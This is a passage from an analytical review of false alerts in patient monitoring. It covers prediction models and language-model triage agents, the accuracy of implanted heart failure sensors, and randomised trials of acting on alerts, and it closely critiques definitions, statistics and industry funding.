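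### Newer models

Researchers have also tried to reduce false alerts with more elaborate models. Kaneko and Inoue (*No More False Alert*, 2026) and Stein, Sun and colleagues (*Prediction of Myasthenia Gravis Worsening*, 2025) trained models to predict deterioration. Kim, Kung and colleagues (*From Days to Minutes*, 2026) and Misro, Sharma and Gowda (*Veritas-RPM*, 2026) tested software agents that decide which readings or alerts need attention. Three of the four teams used data from real people, but all four ran their systems on stored or simulated data, so the results don't show what happens when staff act on the alerts.

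| | Tested on | False alerts | Missed deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko and Inoue | Real residents of one Japanese nursing home | 74, down from 135 | 239 of 250, down from 243 |
| Stein and colleagues | 30 real patients at home | 1 or 2 per patient per week | 35% or 18% |
| Kim and colleagues | 500 readings from 340 real patients at home | 52, down from 148 | 12 of 104, up from 2 |
| Misro and colleagues | 98 synthetic cases | 16 of 98 | None in the test |

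Kaneko and Inoue used the daily notes that staff keep on meals, toileting, bathing and vital signs to predict whether a resident would be unwell the next day. They counted a resident as unwell if that day's notes contained a word such as "fever" or "nausea", which happened on about 1% of days. They trained the model with a contrastive loss, a penalty that pushes its internal representations of true and false alerts apart. Its positive predictive value was 12.9%, compared with 4.9% for the same network trained in the ordinary way.

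The new model did better on both kinds of error, but it still caught only 11 of 250 deterioration days, a sensitivity of 4%. Another version, trained on extra copies of the rare deterioration days, caught 110 but sent 2,660 false alerts, about 26 more for each extra day caught. For every 50 residents, this version would send about six alerts a day, while the first would send one every five days. A nursing home should prefer the version that sends more alerts if it considers a miss worse than 26 false alerts and its staff can handle the volume.

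Seven of the 11 correct alerts were also about residents who were already unwell that day, so they were not early warnings. The model sent ten alerts about such residents. Of its 75 alerts about everyone else, four were correct, a PPV of about 5%. A rule that predicted another bad day for anyone already unwell would have had a PPV of about 34% and caught about 86 of the 250 days. It would beat the model on both measures, but staff would learn nothing from it because they already know who is unwell. A useful evaluation would count only the first day of each illness.

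The gain also varied with the period tested. When Kaneko and Inoue repeated the test on five different splits of the data, the average PPV was 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points. The new model had the highest PPV in all five splits. The network could match that PPV with ordinary training and a much stricter threshold, but it then caught very few deteriorations.

**Myasthenia gravis** is an autoimmune disease that causes fluctuating muscle weakness and can stop a patient from breathing. Stein and colleagues monitored 30 patients for 12 weeks with an activity tracker, weekly breathing tests and weekly questionnaires. They counted a deterioration when a clinical muscle score worsened by at least three points, when the disease put the patient in hospital, or when the patient reported a flare-up. For each patient, they trained the model on all the others and then tested it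 on that patient.

At a threshold that produced one false alert per patient per week, the model caught 65% of deteriorations (confidence interval 48% to 83%). At a less strict threshold that produced two, it caught 82% (60% to 100%). A clinic with 50 patients would therefore have to handle 50 or 100 false alerts a week. Over 12 weeks, the less strict threshold would add 12 false alerts per patient. If each patient had one deterioration in that time, there would be about 70 more false alerts for each extra deterioration caught.

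These sensitivities may not be much better than chance. The model was trained to send alerts on any of the seven days before a deterioration. If one alert in that week is enough to count as a detection, then alerts on random days would catch about 66% of deteriorations at an average of one alert a week, and about 91% at two a week. Stein and colleagues' comparison of their model (AUC 0.85) with a random predictor (AUC 0.59) does not show what random alerts would catch at one or two false alerts a week, because the random predictor sent alerts at a single rate.

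Stein and colleagues suggest accepting more false alerts for patients with frequent flare-ups than for those whose disease is well controlled. This follows from the threshold formula if a flare-up is equally harmful and treatable in both groups. The model's probabilities would also need to be accurate enough to tell the groups apart, and 30 patients are too few to show that they are.

### Language models that filter alerts

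A nurse who receives an alert usually looks at the patient's diagnoses, drugs and earlier readings before deciding what to do. Kim and colleagues gave that task to Sentinel, an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.6. For each reading, Sentinel can search the patient's records with 21 software tools, then assigns it one of four levels: emergency (contact within an hour), urgent (contact within a day), monitor or not an issue.

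Six clinicians graded the same 500 readings of blood pressure, oxygen saturation and weight, with three clinicians grading each reading. The researchers used the majority vote as the correct answer and dropped 33 readings on which all three disagreed. They also compared Sentinel with fixed limits and with an adaptive rule that flagged departures from each patient's previous 30 days.

| | Sensitivity | False alerts | Missed | PPV |
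|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 98% | 148 | 2 | 41% |
| Sentinel | 88% | 52 | 12 | 64% |
| Adaptive rule | 18% | 22 | 85 | 46% |

Sentinel sent 96 fewer false alerts than the fixed limits but missed ten more readings that needed contact, so it is the better choice only if a miss is less than about ten times as bad as a false alert. However, at least 11 of its 12 misses were readings that could wait up to a day, because it correctly labelled 23 of the 24 emergencies. Sentinel also put emergencies in a separate group, while the fixed limits gave every alert the same priority. For a busy service, separating emergencies may be worth more than the reduction in false alerts.

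The adaptive rule compared each reading with the patient's own baseline. It missed 85 of 104 readings that needed contact because it treated values that had been abnormal for weeks as normal for that patient.

The clinicians' votes are a weak standard. Two clinicians gave a reading the same grade only 60% of the time, and a clinician who graded a reading twice gave it the same grade 76% of the time. Their median time per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds. Nobody checked what later happened to the patients. Sentinel's sensitivity falls to 80% if the correct answer is the most serious grade any of the three clinicians gave, rather than the result of their vote.

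Kim and colleagues argue that some of Sentinel's apparent false alerts were correct. Two doctors re-graded the 17 readings where Sentinel's grade was furthest above the clinicians' majority grade. After discussion, they raised all 17 grades, though six remained below Sentinel's. They could see Sentinel's reasoning, which may have influenced them. They did not re-grade the readings Sentinel had missed, so the re-grading could only improve its results. AnsibleHealth, the monitoring company that developed Sentinel, funded the study, and the six clinicians who graded the readings are among its authors.

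In this sample, 22% of readings needed action. In a service where only 2% did, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 11%.

Cost limits where such an agent can be used. Processing each reading took about a minute and a half and cost $0.34, which is affordable for a patient who takes three readings a day. For a sensor that reports every minute, the agent would cost about $490 per patient per day. A service could run simple filters first and give the agent only the remaining alerts. With about nine alerts a day, as in Copenhagen after filtering, the agent would cost about $3 per patient per day, but it could not detect deterioration if the filters had removed the relevant alerts.

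Veritas-RPM is meant to run after an existing system has produced an alert. One software agent checks for loose probes, another for movement, and others for conditions such as chronic lung disease. A final agent resolves conflicts between their results. Misro and colleagues tested it on 98 invented cases, and it suppressed 82 of the alerts. Most of its failures involved several agents. It suppressed none of the three alerts in which a possible probe fault coincided with a medical condition.

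All 98 test cases were false alerts, so software that suppressed every alert, even one for a cardiac arrest, would have scored 100%. The test therefore provides no evidence about missed deterioration. The designers had also built the system around the same kinds of false alert that they used to generate the cases. The test provides no evidence about language models either, because its agents followed fixed rules. Misro and colleagues plan a trial on 200 real cases, but its main target is a 40% reduction in false escalations compared with a single language model. Without a matching limit on missed deteriorations, a system could meet that target by becoming less sensitive.

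*VitalAgent* (2026) describes a more cautious use of a language model, in software that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Fixed criteria decide whether the rhythm is present, and the language model cannot overrule them. After an alert, the system normally holds back repeats, but the language model can allow another if it rates the situation as having become more urgent. This reduces the danger of a pause like P-WIN's, during which a patient may get worse after staff have dismissed the first alert. However, the language model cannot remove false first alerts, so their number still depends on the fixed criteria.

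## Accuracy studies of implanted heart failure sensors

The Copenhagen researchers saw only three serious events during or just after monitoring, partly because they monitored each patient for at most eight days. Implanted heart devices take measurements for years without any effort from the patient. Many people with heart failure already have a defibrillator, which stops dangerous heart rhythms with a shock, and some of these devices also coordinate the heartbeat. Researchers can therefore record hundreds of hospital admissions and count false alerts per patient-year (one patient monitored for one year).

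Implanted heart failure sensors send far fewer alerts than monitoring systems in acute care. Most send 0.5 to 1.5 false alerts per patient-year, while the Copenhagen system sent about nine alerts per patient per day, even after filtering. Comparing implanted systems with each other is harder because researchers disagree about what counts as a false alert.

### From sensor readings to an alert

The oldest algorithms use only chest impedance, the chest's resistance to a small electric current. Fluid conducts electricity well, so impedance falls as fluid collects in the lungs. Medtronic introduced the first such algorithm, OptiVol, in 2004. *Bioimpedance Alerts from Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices* points out that any change in chest fluid affects the measurement, so a fall is not specific to heart failure. A chest infection, for example, can cause a false alert.

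Abbott's CorVue also relies on impedance. It takes 12 measurements a day and compares their average with that of the previous 12 to 14 days. It sends an alert when the daily average has been low for 13 or 14 days in a row, depending on the device.

Newer algorithms combine several signs. HeartLogic, made by Boston Scientific, uses five kinds of measurement, which *Remote Management of Heart Failure in Patients with Implantable Devices* links to these changes in the body:

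| Measurement | Change as heart failure worsens |
|---|---|
| Heart sounds | The first sound weakens and a third sound gets stronger |
| Breathing | Faster and shallower |
| Chest impedance | Falls as fluid builds up |
| Heart rate at night | Rises |
| Activity | Falls as the patient tires |

HeartLogic compares these measurements with the patient's baseline and calculates a daily index from 0 to 100. An alert starts when the index reaches 16 and ends when it drops below 6. This gap prevents repeated alerts when the index hovers around 16, but it makes alerts last longer. In a Liverpool clinic, they lasted 36 days on average.

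Biotronik's HeartInsight combines seven measurements, including impedance, activity, heart rate and irregular beats. It sends an alert only after its index has stayed above the threshold for three days. TriageHF, the Medtronic score used earlier to compare three cut-offs, includes OptiVol.

### SENSE-HF and the definition of a true alert

*Sensitivity and positive predictive value of implantable intrathoracic impedance monitoring* (2011) reports SENSE-HF, a study of OptiVol in 501 patients who had just received a device. For the first six months, the researchers hid the results from patients and doctors. OptiVol flagged a possible build-up of fluid 253 times, and patients were admitted to hospital for heart failure 58 times. It predicted 12 of those admissions, a sensitivity of 20.7% and a positive predictive value of 4.7%.

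In the next phase, the device alerted the patients. Doctors assessed 210 of them within 30 days of their first alert and found that heart failure had worsened in 80, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 38.1%. There were about 20 false alerts for each true one by the first definition and fewer than two by the second.

The definition explains only part of the difference. By the second phase the devices had been in place for at least six months, and OptiVol's sensitivity had already risen to 42.1% by the end of the first phase. Doctors also knew about the alerts, which may have led them to look harder for symptoms.

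Finding swollen ankles early is usually worth less than preventing a hospital admission, so the higher PPV would not make the alerts eight times as useful, even if the definition explained the whole difference. A clinic that compares the harm of a miss with the harm of a false alert needs to use the same definition for both. If it values each true alert as a prevented admission but uses the PPV for worsening symptoms, it will set the threshold too low.

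### What a stricter threshold costs

Kenny and colleagues included 42 studies in their 2025 assessment: 19 of HeartLogic, 14 of TriageHF, eight of CorVue and one of HeartInsight. They did not combine the results statistically because the studies were too different. The HeartInsight study is useful because it tests three thresholds on the same patients.

D'Onofrio, Solimene and colleagues (2022) developed the algorithm on data from about half of 918 patients and tested it on the rest, in *Combining home monitoring temporal trends from implanted defibrillators*. The table shows the test results for a broad outcome: a heart failure admission, outpatient intravenous treatment, or death related to heart failure.

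| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alerts per patient-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 64.5% | 75.3% | 1.05 |
| 4.0 | 59.7% | 82.0% | 0.85 |
| 4.5 (default) | 54.8% | 86.5% | 0.67 |

The confidence interval for the 86.5% specificity is only 0.2 percentage points wide, which suggests that the researchers counted days instead of patients. If so, patients spent about 49 event-free days a year in an alert state. A long run of such days counts as one false alert, which would explain why the system had so few false alerts at this specificity.

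The published positive predictive values imply roughly ten events per 100 patient-years. The default threshold would then catch 5.5 events and send 67 false alerts per 100 patient-years. Lowering the threshold to 4.0 would add about 37 false alerts for each extra event caught, and lowering it again to 3.5 would add about 42. These estimates are imprecise because the sensitivities at the three thresholds correspond to 34, 37 and 40 of 62 events, so each reduction in the threshold caught only three more events.

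For a patient's first heart failure admission after receiving the device, sensitivity was 65.5% at thresholds of both 4.5 and 4.0, so lowering the threshold to 4.0 added false alerts without catching more of these admissions. Adding the patient's general risk at the start of the study was a better way to reduce false alerts, lowering them from 0.76 to 0.69 per patient-year with no loss of sensitivity.

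Researchers set HeartLogic's threshold at 16 using a development group of 500 patients, in whom they "balanced sensitivity and specificity", according to Cardiovascular Business' *AHA 2016* (2016). Vigdor and colleagues (2020) compared thresholds of 16 and 20 in a study of 80 patients. The higher threshold raised specificity from 61% to 90% but lowered sensitivity from 92% to 69%, which Kenny and colleagues describe as acceptable. These percentages correspond to 19 fewer patients with a false alert and three more with a missed event, so the higher threshold is better only if a missed event is less than about six times as bad as a false alert.

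### Why HeartLogic's false alert rate varies

MultiSENSE, the study in which researchers developed and validated HeartLogic, hid the index from doctors. So did Sauer, Stolen and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the Precision Event Monitoring for Patients With Heart Failure*, who followed 2,155 patients at 103 sites for a year. In the other three studies in the table, staff could see the alerts and respond:

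- Llewellyn, Goode and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of real-world application of cardiac implantable electronic device-based multi-sensor algorithm*, followed 212 patients in Liverpool.
- Garcia, Gras and colleagues (2025), in *Impact and safety of remote monitoring of heart failure patients*, followed 309 patients at ten French centres.
- Feijen, Egorova and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a HeartLogic™ Based Care Path*, used early fluid retention as the outcome.

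| Study | Staff saw alerts | Events counted | Sensitivity | Unneeded alerts per patient-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSENSE validation | No | Admissions and some clinic visits | 70% | 1.56 "false" |
| Sauer and colleagues | No | Admissions and outpatient visits | 78% | 1.18 "false" |
| Llewellyn and colleagues | Yes | Admissions | 100% | 0.60 "false" |
| Garcia and colleagues | Yes | Admissions | 67% | 0.74 "unexplained" |
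| Feijen and colleagues | Yes | Fluid retention | 79% | 0.23 "unexplained" |

The studies that hid the alerts from clinicians found more unneeded alerts than those that showed them. Early treatment may explain some of the difference by ending alerts sooner and preventing new ones. Patients in Liverpool spent 9% of their time in an alert state, compared with 17% in MultiSENSE. The Liverpool patients may also have been less ill, since only 5% had been in hospital with heart failure in the year before.

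Definitions explain much of the rest. The Liverpool clinic received 197 alerts, and its PPV could be anywhere from 8% to 51%:

| An alert is true if it comes with | True alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| A heart failure admission | At most 15 | 8% |
| Signs or symptoms of heart failure | 57 | 29% |
| The above, or any action by staff in a patient without symptoms | 72 | 37% |
| The above, or symptoms of another illness | 101 | 51% |

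Llewellyn and colleagues report the 29% and 51% figures, and the other two can be calculated from their counts. The remaining 96 alerts were "unexplained", but staff did not speak to the patient after 62 of the 197 alerts, so some of those patients may have had unrecorded symptoms.

The French definition depends even more on what staff did. Garcia and colleagues called an alert unexplained if no treatment change or hospital admission followed. Their protocol told doctors to increase diuretics for three to five days unless there was an obvious reason to think the alert was false. If doctors had followed it after every alert, the unexplained rate would have been close to zero, however poor the algorithm was. In practice, they changed treatment after 39.6% of the 406 alerts. When they didn't, the most common reason was that the patient seemed stable. Only about 16 alerts, or 4%, preceded a heart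 failure admission.

*Prospective evaluation of the multisensor HeartLogic algorithm for heart failure monitoring* counts early symptoms and changes in treatment as well as admissions, so that an alert that prevents an admission is not treated as false. By that standard, 60 of the 100 alerts were meaningful, though some of these may have led to needless treatment.

Staff decisions can also affect the sensitivity figures. All 15 heart failure admissions in Liverpool happened during an alert, although patients were in an alert state only 9% of the time, so chance cannot explain the overlap. But 31 alerts led to hospital admission for some condition, so some of the 15 admissions may have happened because of the alerts. With only 15 admissions, the confidence interval for sensitivity is also wide, at 78% to 100%.

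In France, an alert was active in the 34 days before 16 of 24 admissions (67%, confidence interval 45% to 84%). Even with such a long window, alerts at random times would have preceded only about a fifth of admissions, so the algorithm clearly did better than chance. In 14 of the 16 cases, doctors changed the patient's drugs beforehand but did not prevent the admission.

The study by Sauer and colleagues provides the best evidence of how HeartLogic itself performs, because it was large and hid the alerts. At its rate of 1.18 false alerts per patient-year, a clinic with 1,000 patients would receive about 23 false alerts a week. The workload would be larger than this, because the system sends a reminder every week while an alert lasts. In Liverpool, 197 alerts produced 957 transmissions, and managing the 212 patients took 257 hours over the year.

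Llewellyn and colleagues consider unnecessary treatment after a false alert unlikely, because staff review the data before acting. The French results somewhat support this view. Two patients had a marked rise in creatinine, a sign of strain on the kidneys, and two had symptoms of low blood pressure. But the study had no control group and did not report how many patients took extra diuretics they didn't need.

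### CorVue and the quality of the studies

Results for CorVue vary even more. Kenny and colleagues list these cohorts:

| Study | Patients | Sensitivity | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binkley (2012) | 61 | 62% | 19 of 32 |
| Forleo (2013) | 80 | 62% | 32 of 56 |
| Benezet-Mazuecos (2016) | 70 | 20% | 99 of 104 |
| Palfy (2018) | 53 | 24% | 99 of 105 |
| Wakabayashi (2021) | 49 | 68% | 76 of 96 |

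In the two cohorts with 99 false alerts, specificity was 77% and 70%. An alert was therefore slightly less likely when a heart failure event followed than when none did, so the alerts did not help doctors predict these events. The two results may not be independent, because the cohorts may share patients. Benezet-Mazuecos is also an author of the later study, Palfy, Benezet-Mazuecos and colleagues (2018), *CorVue algorithm efficacy to predict heart failure in real life*.

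Differences in how the studies defined a false alert cannot explain this spread. Forleo's study counted an alert as false if no event followed within 14 days, while Palfy's set no time limit. A longer window should produce fewer false alerts, but Palfy's study found many more. Most of these studies were small and recorded few events, so chance and differences between patients probably contributed. *Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure in Patients with Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* describes another study, DEFEAT-PE, which found a sensitivity of 21.6% with 0.9 false alerts per patient-year. That is close to OptiVol's result in SENSE-HF and suggests that impedance alone is a poor predictor.

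Kenny and colleagues judged all the accuracy studies of CorVue, HeartLogic and HeartInsight to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of problems in the data analysis, such as missing data and too few patients with an event. None of the 42 studies was a randomised trial.

Device makers are also involved in this research. One of the Liverpool study's five authors works for Boston Scientific, and Kenny and colleagues found six of their 42 studies through extra searches that included company submissions and websites. Neither fact shows that a result is wrong, but the Liverpool counts show how much the choice of definition can raise the PPV, and a company that sells the device benefits from a higher one.

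### Ignoring short alerts

TriageHF's results also depend on how often the device sends its data. Zile and colleagues (2020), whose study Kenny and colleagues include, analysed records from more than 20,000 patients. The high-risk category had a sensitivity of 39% with monthly transmissions and 51% with daily ones. A service can therefore miss fewer deteriorations by collecting data more often, without changing the threshold, although this may also produce more false alerts.

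García Iglesias, Ledesma Oloriz and colleagues (2025), in *Triage-HF Validation in Heart Failure Clinical Practice*, propose ignoring medium-risk alerts that last less than a week. In their 39 patients, no heart failure event followed any of the 35 short alerts, while 12 events followed the 154 longer ones. They say ignoring the short alerts raises specificity from 44% to 76%. The 44% appears to come from earlier research, because their own counts give about 70% before the change. On those counts, the improvement is about six percentage points.

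The safety of this rule is also uncertain. Even if short alerts were as risky as long ones, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no events after 35 short alerts. Like any persistence rule, it also delays the response to true alerts, in this case by a week. Events occurred an average of 15 days after medium-risk alerts, so the wait would use up about half the time available for treatment.

### Daily weight and a sensor vest

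Most people with heart failure have no implanted sensor, and guidelines recommend that they weigh themselves every day. Cuba Gyllensten, Bonomi and colleagues (2016), in *Early Indication of Decompensated Heart Failure in Patients on Home-Telemonitoring*, tested weight-based alert rules in 91 patients in Germany and Spain. The patients also used a vest that measures chest impedance from outside the body. The researchers divided the records into two-week periods and checked whether an alert came in the two weeks before a heart failure admission.

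The last column converts their specificity into the number of two-week periods with a false alert in a year.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | False-alert periods per patient-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over 2 kg in 3 days | 13% | 87% | 3.4 |
| Gain over 1.8 kg in a week | 27% | 87% | 3.4 |
| Gain over 0.9 kg in a day | 67% | 56% | 11 |
| Best weight trend | 33% | 91% | 2.3 |
| Best vest trend | 60% | 96% | 1.0 |

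The first rule, from a European guideline, did no better than chance. It produced alerts in 13% of periods before an admission and 13% of other periods. The one-day rule, from an American guideline, caught more admissions but would produce false alerts in nearly half of all periods. Under that guideline, patients first restrict salt and water and contact staff only if the weight gain continues, so following the full advice should produce fewer alerts. Trends did better than most simple rules because they smooth out daily fluctuations.

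Weight may also change too late. Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues explain that pressure in the circulation is thought to rise before fluid accumulates.

The vest's false alert rate is close to HeartLogic's, but its sensitivity is based on only ten admissions. It caught six of them, and the confidence interval for sensitivity is 26% to 88%. At least one author was employed by Philips Research, which develops monitoring technology.

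The larger problem is missing readings. Patients had 24 heart failure admissions during the study, but the researchers excluded 12 because the patients had used the vest too rarely beforehand, and the best vest algorithm lacked enough data for another two. If all 14 count as missed, the vest's sensitivity falls from 60% to 25%. The one-day weight rule lacked enough readings for nine admissions, and counting those as missed lowers its sensitivity from 67% to 42%. An implanted sensor avoids most of these gaps because it keeps measuring when the patient feels too ill to step on a scale or put on a vest.

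## Randomised trials: does acting on alerts help patients?

Implanted sensors can warn of a heart failure admission weeks ahead, but the warning helps patients only if staff respond effectively. Randomised trials test this by measuring the net effect on patients of true alerts, false alerts and staff responses to both.

Equally accurate software could reduce or increase admissions in a trial, depending on how often false alerts lead to needless admissions. The virtual ward with 56 true alerts and 93 false ones in 1,000 stays would have 70 admissions without alerts. If acting on a true alert prevents an admission a quarter of the time, and one false alert in ten leads to a needless admission, alerts would prevent 14 admissions and cause 9, leaving 65. If one false alert in five leads to a needless admission, alerts would cause 19, and the total would be 75.

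### DOT-HF: more alerts and more admissions

The DOT-HF trial gives the clearest sign that alerts can harm patients. *Intrathoracic impedance monitoring, audible patient alerts, and outcome* (2011) reports its results for 335 people with heart failure and an implanted defibrillator. All the devices had OptiVol, Medtronic's algorithm for detecting fluid in the chest. In the alert group, the device sounded an alarm when the fluid measure crossed the threshold, and the doctor could see the data. In the control group, neither patients nor doctors had this information.

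After an alert, the patient saw a doctor, who reviewed the device's data, examined the patient and followed a standard treatment protocol (Assa, Vernooy and van Stipdonk, 2023, *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring*). The table shows the outcomes over an average of 15 months.

| | Alerts | No alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 168 | 167 |
| Died or had a heart failure admission | 48 (29%) | 33 (20%) |
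| Heart failure admissions | 60 | 36 |
| Deaths | 19 | 15 |
| Outpatient visits | 250 | 84 |

The rate of heart failure admission was 79% higher with alerts (hazard ratio 1.79, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 2.95). For every 100 patients monitored for a year, there were about 80 extra outpatient visits and 11 extra admissions. The difference in the main outcome, death or heart failure admission, was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.063).

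False alerts are a likely cause. In SENSE-HF, only 4.7% of OptiVol's detections preceded a heart failure admission. *Digital Technologies to Support Better Outcome and Experience of Care* cites the sound of the alarm as another cause, because patients, families and emergency doctors find it hard to ignore. It describes many of the admissions as short and with low mortality, which suggests that they were often unnecessary.

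Two other findings support this explanation. Patients in the control group were more likely to have signs of heart failure when they came to the clinic, so more of the visits in the alert group may have been unnecessary. Assa and colleagues also report that admissions with no preceding alert were equally common in both groups, so the extra admissions came after alerts.

Earlier detection could also raise the number of admissions by bringing some forward into the follow-up period, but moving every admission two weeks earlier would have added only about one. Earlier detection could explain more of the increase if doctors admitted people with a real build-up of fluid whom they could have treated at home. Those admissions would also be unnecessary, even though the alerts were correct.

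*Digital Technologies to Support Better Outcome and Experience of Care* says the trial stopped early because of the extra admissions, but the trial's report gives slow enrolment as the reason. Stopping a trial because its results look bad tends to exaggerate the harm, while stopping for slow enrolment mainly makes the estimate less precise. The researchers later calculated that a positive result would have been unlikely even if the trial had continued.

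### ALLEVIATE-HF: most alerts went untreated at first

ALLEVIATE-HF used a newer algorithm and a more cautious response. Doctors placed a small Medtronic monitor under the patient's skin, and software combined its measurements of fluid, breathing, heart rhythm and activity into a risk score. Kahwash, Zile and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Intervention Strategy Based on a Risk Score*, describe the response used in the trial's first phase:

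1. A high score sent an alert to a central team of heart failure nurses employed by Medtronic.
2. The nurses checked for reasons to wait. A fever, low blood pressure or recent hospital stay delayed treatment for 7 days, a recent change in heart failure drugs for 14, and a problem with the device for 30.
3. If there was no reason to wait, the patient took extra diuretics for four days, whether or not they had symptoms. Their doctor had chosen the drug and dose in advance.
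4. If the score was still high 14 days after the course ended, the nurses started again, with at most three courses in 90 days.

This phase included 59 patients, and nurses started treatment after 75 of 146 alerts. Symptoms resolved after 80% of the treatment courses given to patients who had symptoms, but the researchers did not set out to compare treated and untreated groups.

In the main trial, *Risk-Based Nurse-Managed Personalized Heart Failure Interventions*, Butler, Kahwash and colleagues (2026) randomised 711 patients to alerts with diuretic treatment or to standard care, and followed them for an average of 17 months. They measured the main outcome with a win ratio, which pairs patients from the two groups and compares them on the most serious outcome first, moving on to symptoms and walking distance only if there is a tie. The alert group had 0.79 wins for every loss (0.62 to 1.01,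 P = 0.06), so it did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant.

The alert group started with better symptom scores, and adjusting for this brought the win ratio to 1.02, almost even. Cardiovascular deaths and heart failure events were more frequent in the alert group, with a hazard ratio of 1.43 (0.95 to 2.15). Worse baseline symptoms can't explain this difference, though it could be due to chance. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *ALLEVIATE-HF*, also notes that 24% of the alert group had previously had a heart attack, compared with 16% of the controls.

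The treatment seemed safe, with three related serious adverse events in 931 courses. Butler and colleagues suggest the approach may have been too conservative. Only 31% of first alerts led to treatment within 14 days. In the alert group, 80 cardiovascular deaths or heart failure events followed a high-risk alert, and in 83% of these the patient had not had the treatment within 14 days. The most common reasons for not giving it were a recent change in heart failure drugs and another medical condition.

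The rules for waiting therefore had a drawback. They protect patients from needless diuretics, but a recent drug change may itself be a sign that someone is getting worse. Even with a low alert threshold, a service can fail to treat deterioration if its rules for acting on alerts are strict.

It is less clear that faster treatment would have changed the result. If treatment made no difference and nurses had treated 31% of all alerts, they would have treated about 25 of the 80 patients before their events. The actual number was about 14, which might suggest that treatment halved the risk. But patients whose treatment was delayed may also have been sicker. Even if treatment halved the risk, treating 31% of alerts would prevent only about 15% of the events that follow them, and the confidence interval for all events includes a reduction of at most 5%. Under-treatment can explain why the alerts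 did not help, but not a higher rate of events.

### Is the response the real intervention?

Tariq Ahmad and Andrew Sauer, cardiologists quoted in the ACC summary, conclude that "alerts are not treatment". They want future trials to test the whole process from alert to action as the intervention. Researchers would decide in advance to measure how soon staff acknowledge an alert, how many alerts they act on within 48 to 72 hours, how often they override alerts and why they delay treatment. The Heart Failure Society of America (HFSA, 2026) similarly concludes that digital monitoring improves outcomes only with defined workflows, clear responsibility and a rapid response.

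DOT-HF shows that responding quickly to alerts is not enough to help patients. The alarms brought patients to the clinic, and more of them were admitted to hospital than in the control group. A service could do well on most of Ahmad and Sauer's measures by acting quickly on false alerts, so trials should also count needless visits, admissions and drug changes.

OptiLink HF used the same OptiVol algorithm but a different response to alerts. The device sent a silent message to the doctor, who was supposed to phone the patient within two working days, ask about symptoms and weight, and decide whether to act. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *Automated Pulmonary Congestion Alert No Benefit In Heart Failure Trial* (2015) reports that, among 1,002 patients, 45% of the alert group died or had a cardiovascular admission within 18 months, compared with 48% of the controls (hazard ratio 0.87,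 0.72 to 1.04).

The corresponding hazard ratio in DOT-HF was 1.52, and a gap that large between the trials would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because DOT-HF counted only heart failure admissions and the patients differed. But Assa and colleagues report that OptiLink HF also found significantly fewer deaths and heart failure admissions combined, a secondary outcome that matches the main one in DOT-HF. This supports Ahmad and Sauer's view that the response to an alert matters, although the trial with the better result used a phone call rather than an alarm and clinic visit.

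OptiLink HF might have had better results if staff had acted on more alerts. Of the 1,748 alerts, 76% reached a doctor, and doctors took medical action after 30% of those, or about 400 alerts (23% of the total). When doctors took no action, the patient usually had no visible signs or symptoms of worsening heart failure. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* (Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff never contacted the patient in 12.4% of cases and did so late in 10.8%.

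*Remote Monitoring with Appropriate Reaction to Alerts Was Associated with Improved Outcomes* compares patients in OptiLink HF by how staff responded to alerts. An appropriate response meant a call within two working days, follow-up according to the protocol and medical treatment. But patients were not randomised to appropriate or inappropriate responses, and those who answer the phone and keep appointments may do better anyway. Because treatment was one of the criteria, a doctor who rightly gave no treatment after a false alert may have been counted as responding inappropriately.

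Assa and colleagues also point out that OptiVol alerts come an average of 13 days before symptoms, so a doctor who examines the patient within a few days may find nothing wrong and dismiss a true alert. Changing treatment immediately would make more sense if the alerts were accurate enough, but Assa and colleagues warn that this could be unsafe while their accuracy is in doubt.

In the LIMIT-CHF trial, alerts led directly to a change in diuretic dose. According to *Bioimpedance Alerts from Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices*, this did not significantly reduce heart failure admissions.

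Alerts can speed up clinical decisions, though this helps patients only if the decisions are right. *The MOnitoring Resynchronization dEvices and CARdiac patiEnts (MORE-CARE) Randomized Controlled Trial* covers the first 154 patients in a European trial. The median time from an event detected by the device to a clinical decision was 2 days with automatic alerts and 29 days without. Patients with alerts also made fewer hospital visits, at 2.0 a year compared with 3.2.

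Larger trials of implanted devices give little reason to expect a big average effect. REM-HF randomised 1,650 patients to active remote monitoring or usual care and followed them for 2.8 years. *Artificial intelligence and digital health for volume maintenance in hemodialysis patients* gives a hazard ratio of 1.01 for death or unplanned cardiovascular admission (0.87 to 1.18), which makes a reduction of more than 13% unlikely. *Telemedicine in heart failure* cites a meta-analysis of 11 trials with 5,703 patients that found no effect on deaths or cardiac admissions but more unscheduled visits.

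### Trials in which monitored patients did better

Some trials did find a benefit, usually when the response involved much more than an alert. In the German trial TIM-HF2, 1,538 patients had home telemonitoring or usual care for a year. Heart failure doctors and nurses at a telemedicine centre were available at all hours. In the IN-TIME trial, implanted devices sent data every day, and nurses interviewed patients with abnormal readings and discussed treatment with a doctor. *A randomized clinical trial of home telemonitoring* covers 510 Spanish patients with advanced heart or lung disease, whose readings went to a call centre that could respond immediately.

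The table compares these with the two OptiVol trials, giving the monitored group's result first.

| Trial | Response | Admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT-HF | Alarm, then clinic visit | 60 v 36 for heart failure | 19 v 15 |
| OptiLink HF | Phone call within two working days | No significant difference | 59 v 63 |
| IN-TIME | Nurse interview, then doctor | No significant difference for heart failure | 3.0% v 8.2% |
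| TIM-HF2 | Specialist centre, day and night | 17.8 v 24.2 days lost to cardiovascular admission or death | 7.9 v 11.3 per 100 patient-years |
| Spanish trial | Call centre in real time | 35.4% v 46.9% needed admission or emergency care by day 45 | 12.9% v 19.3%, not significant |

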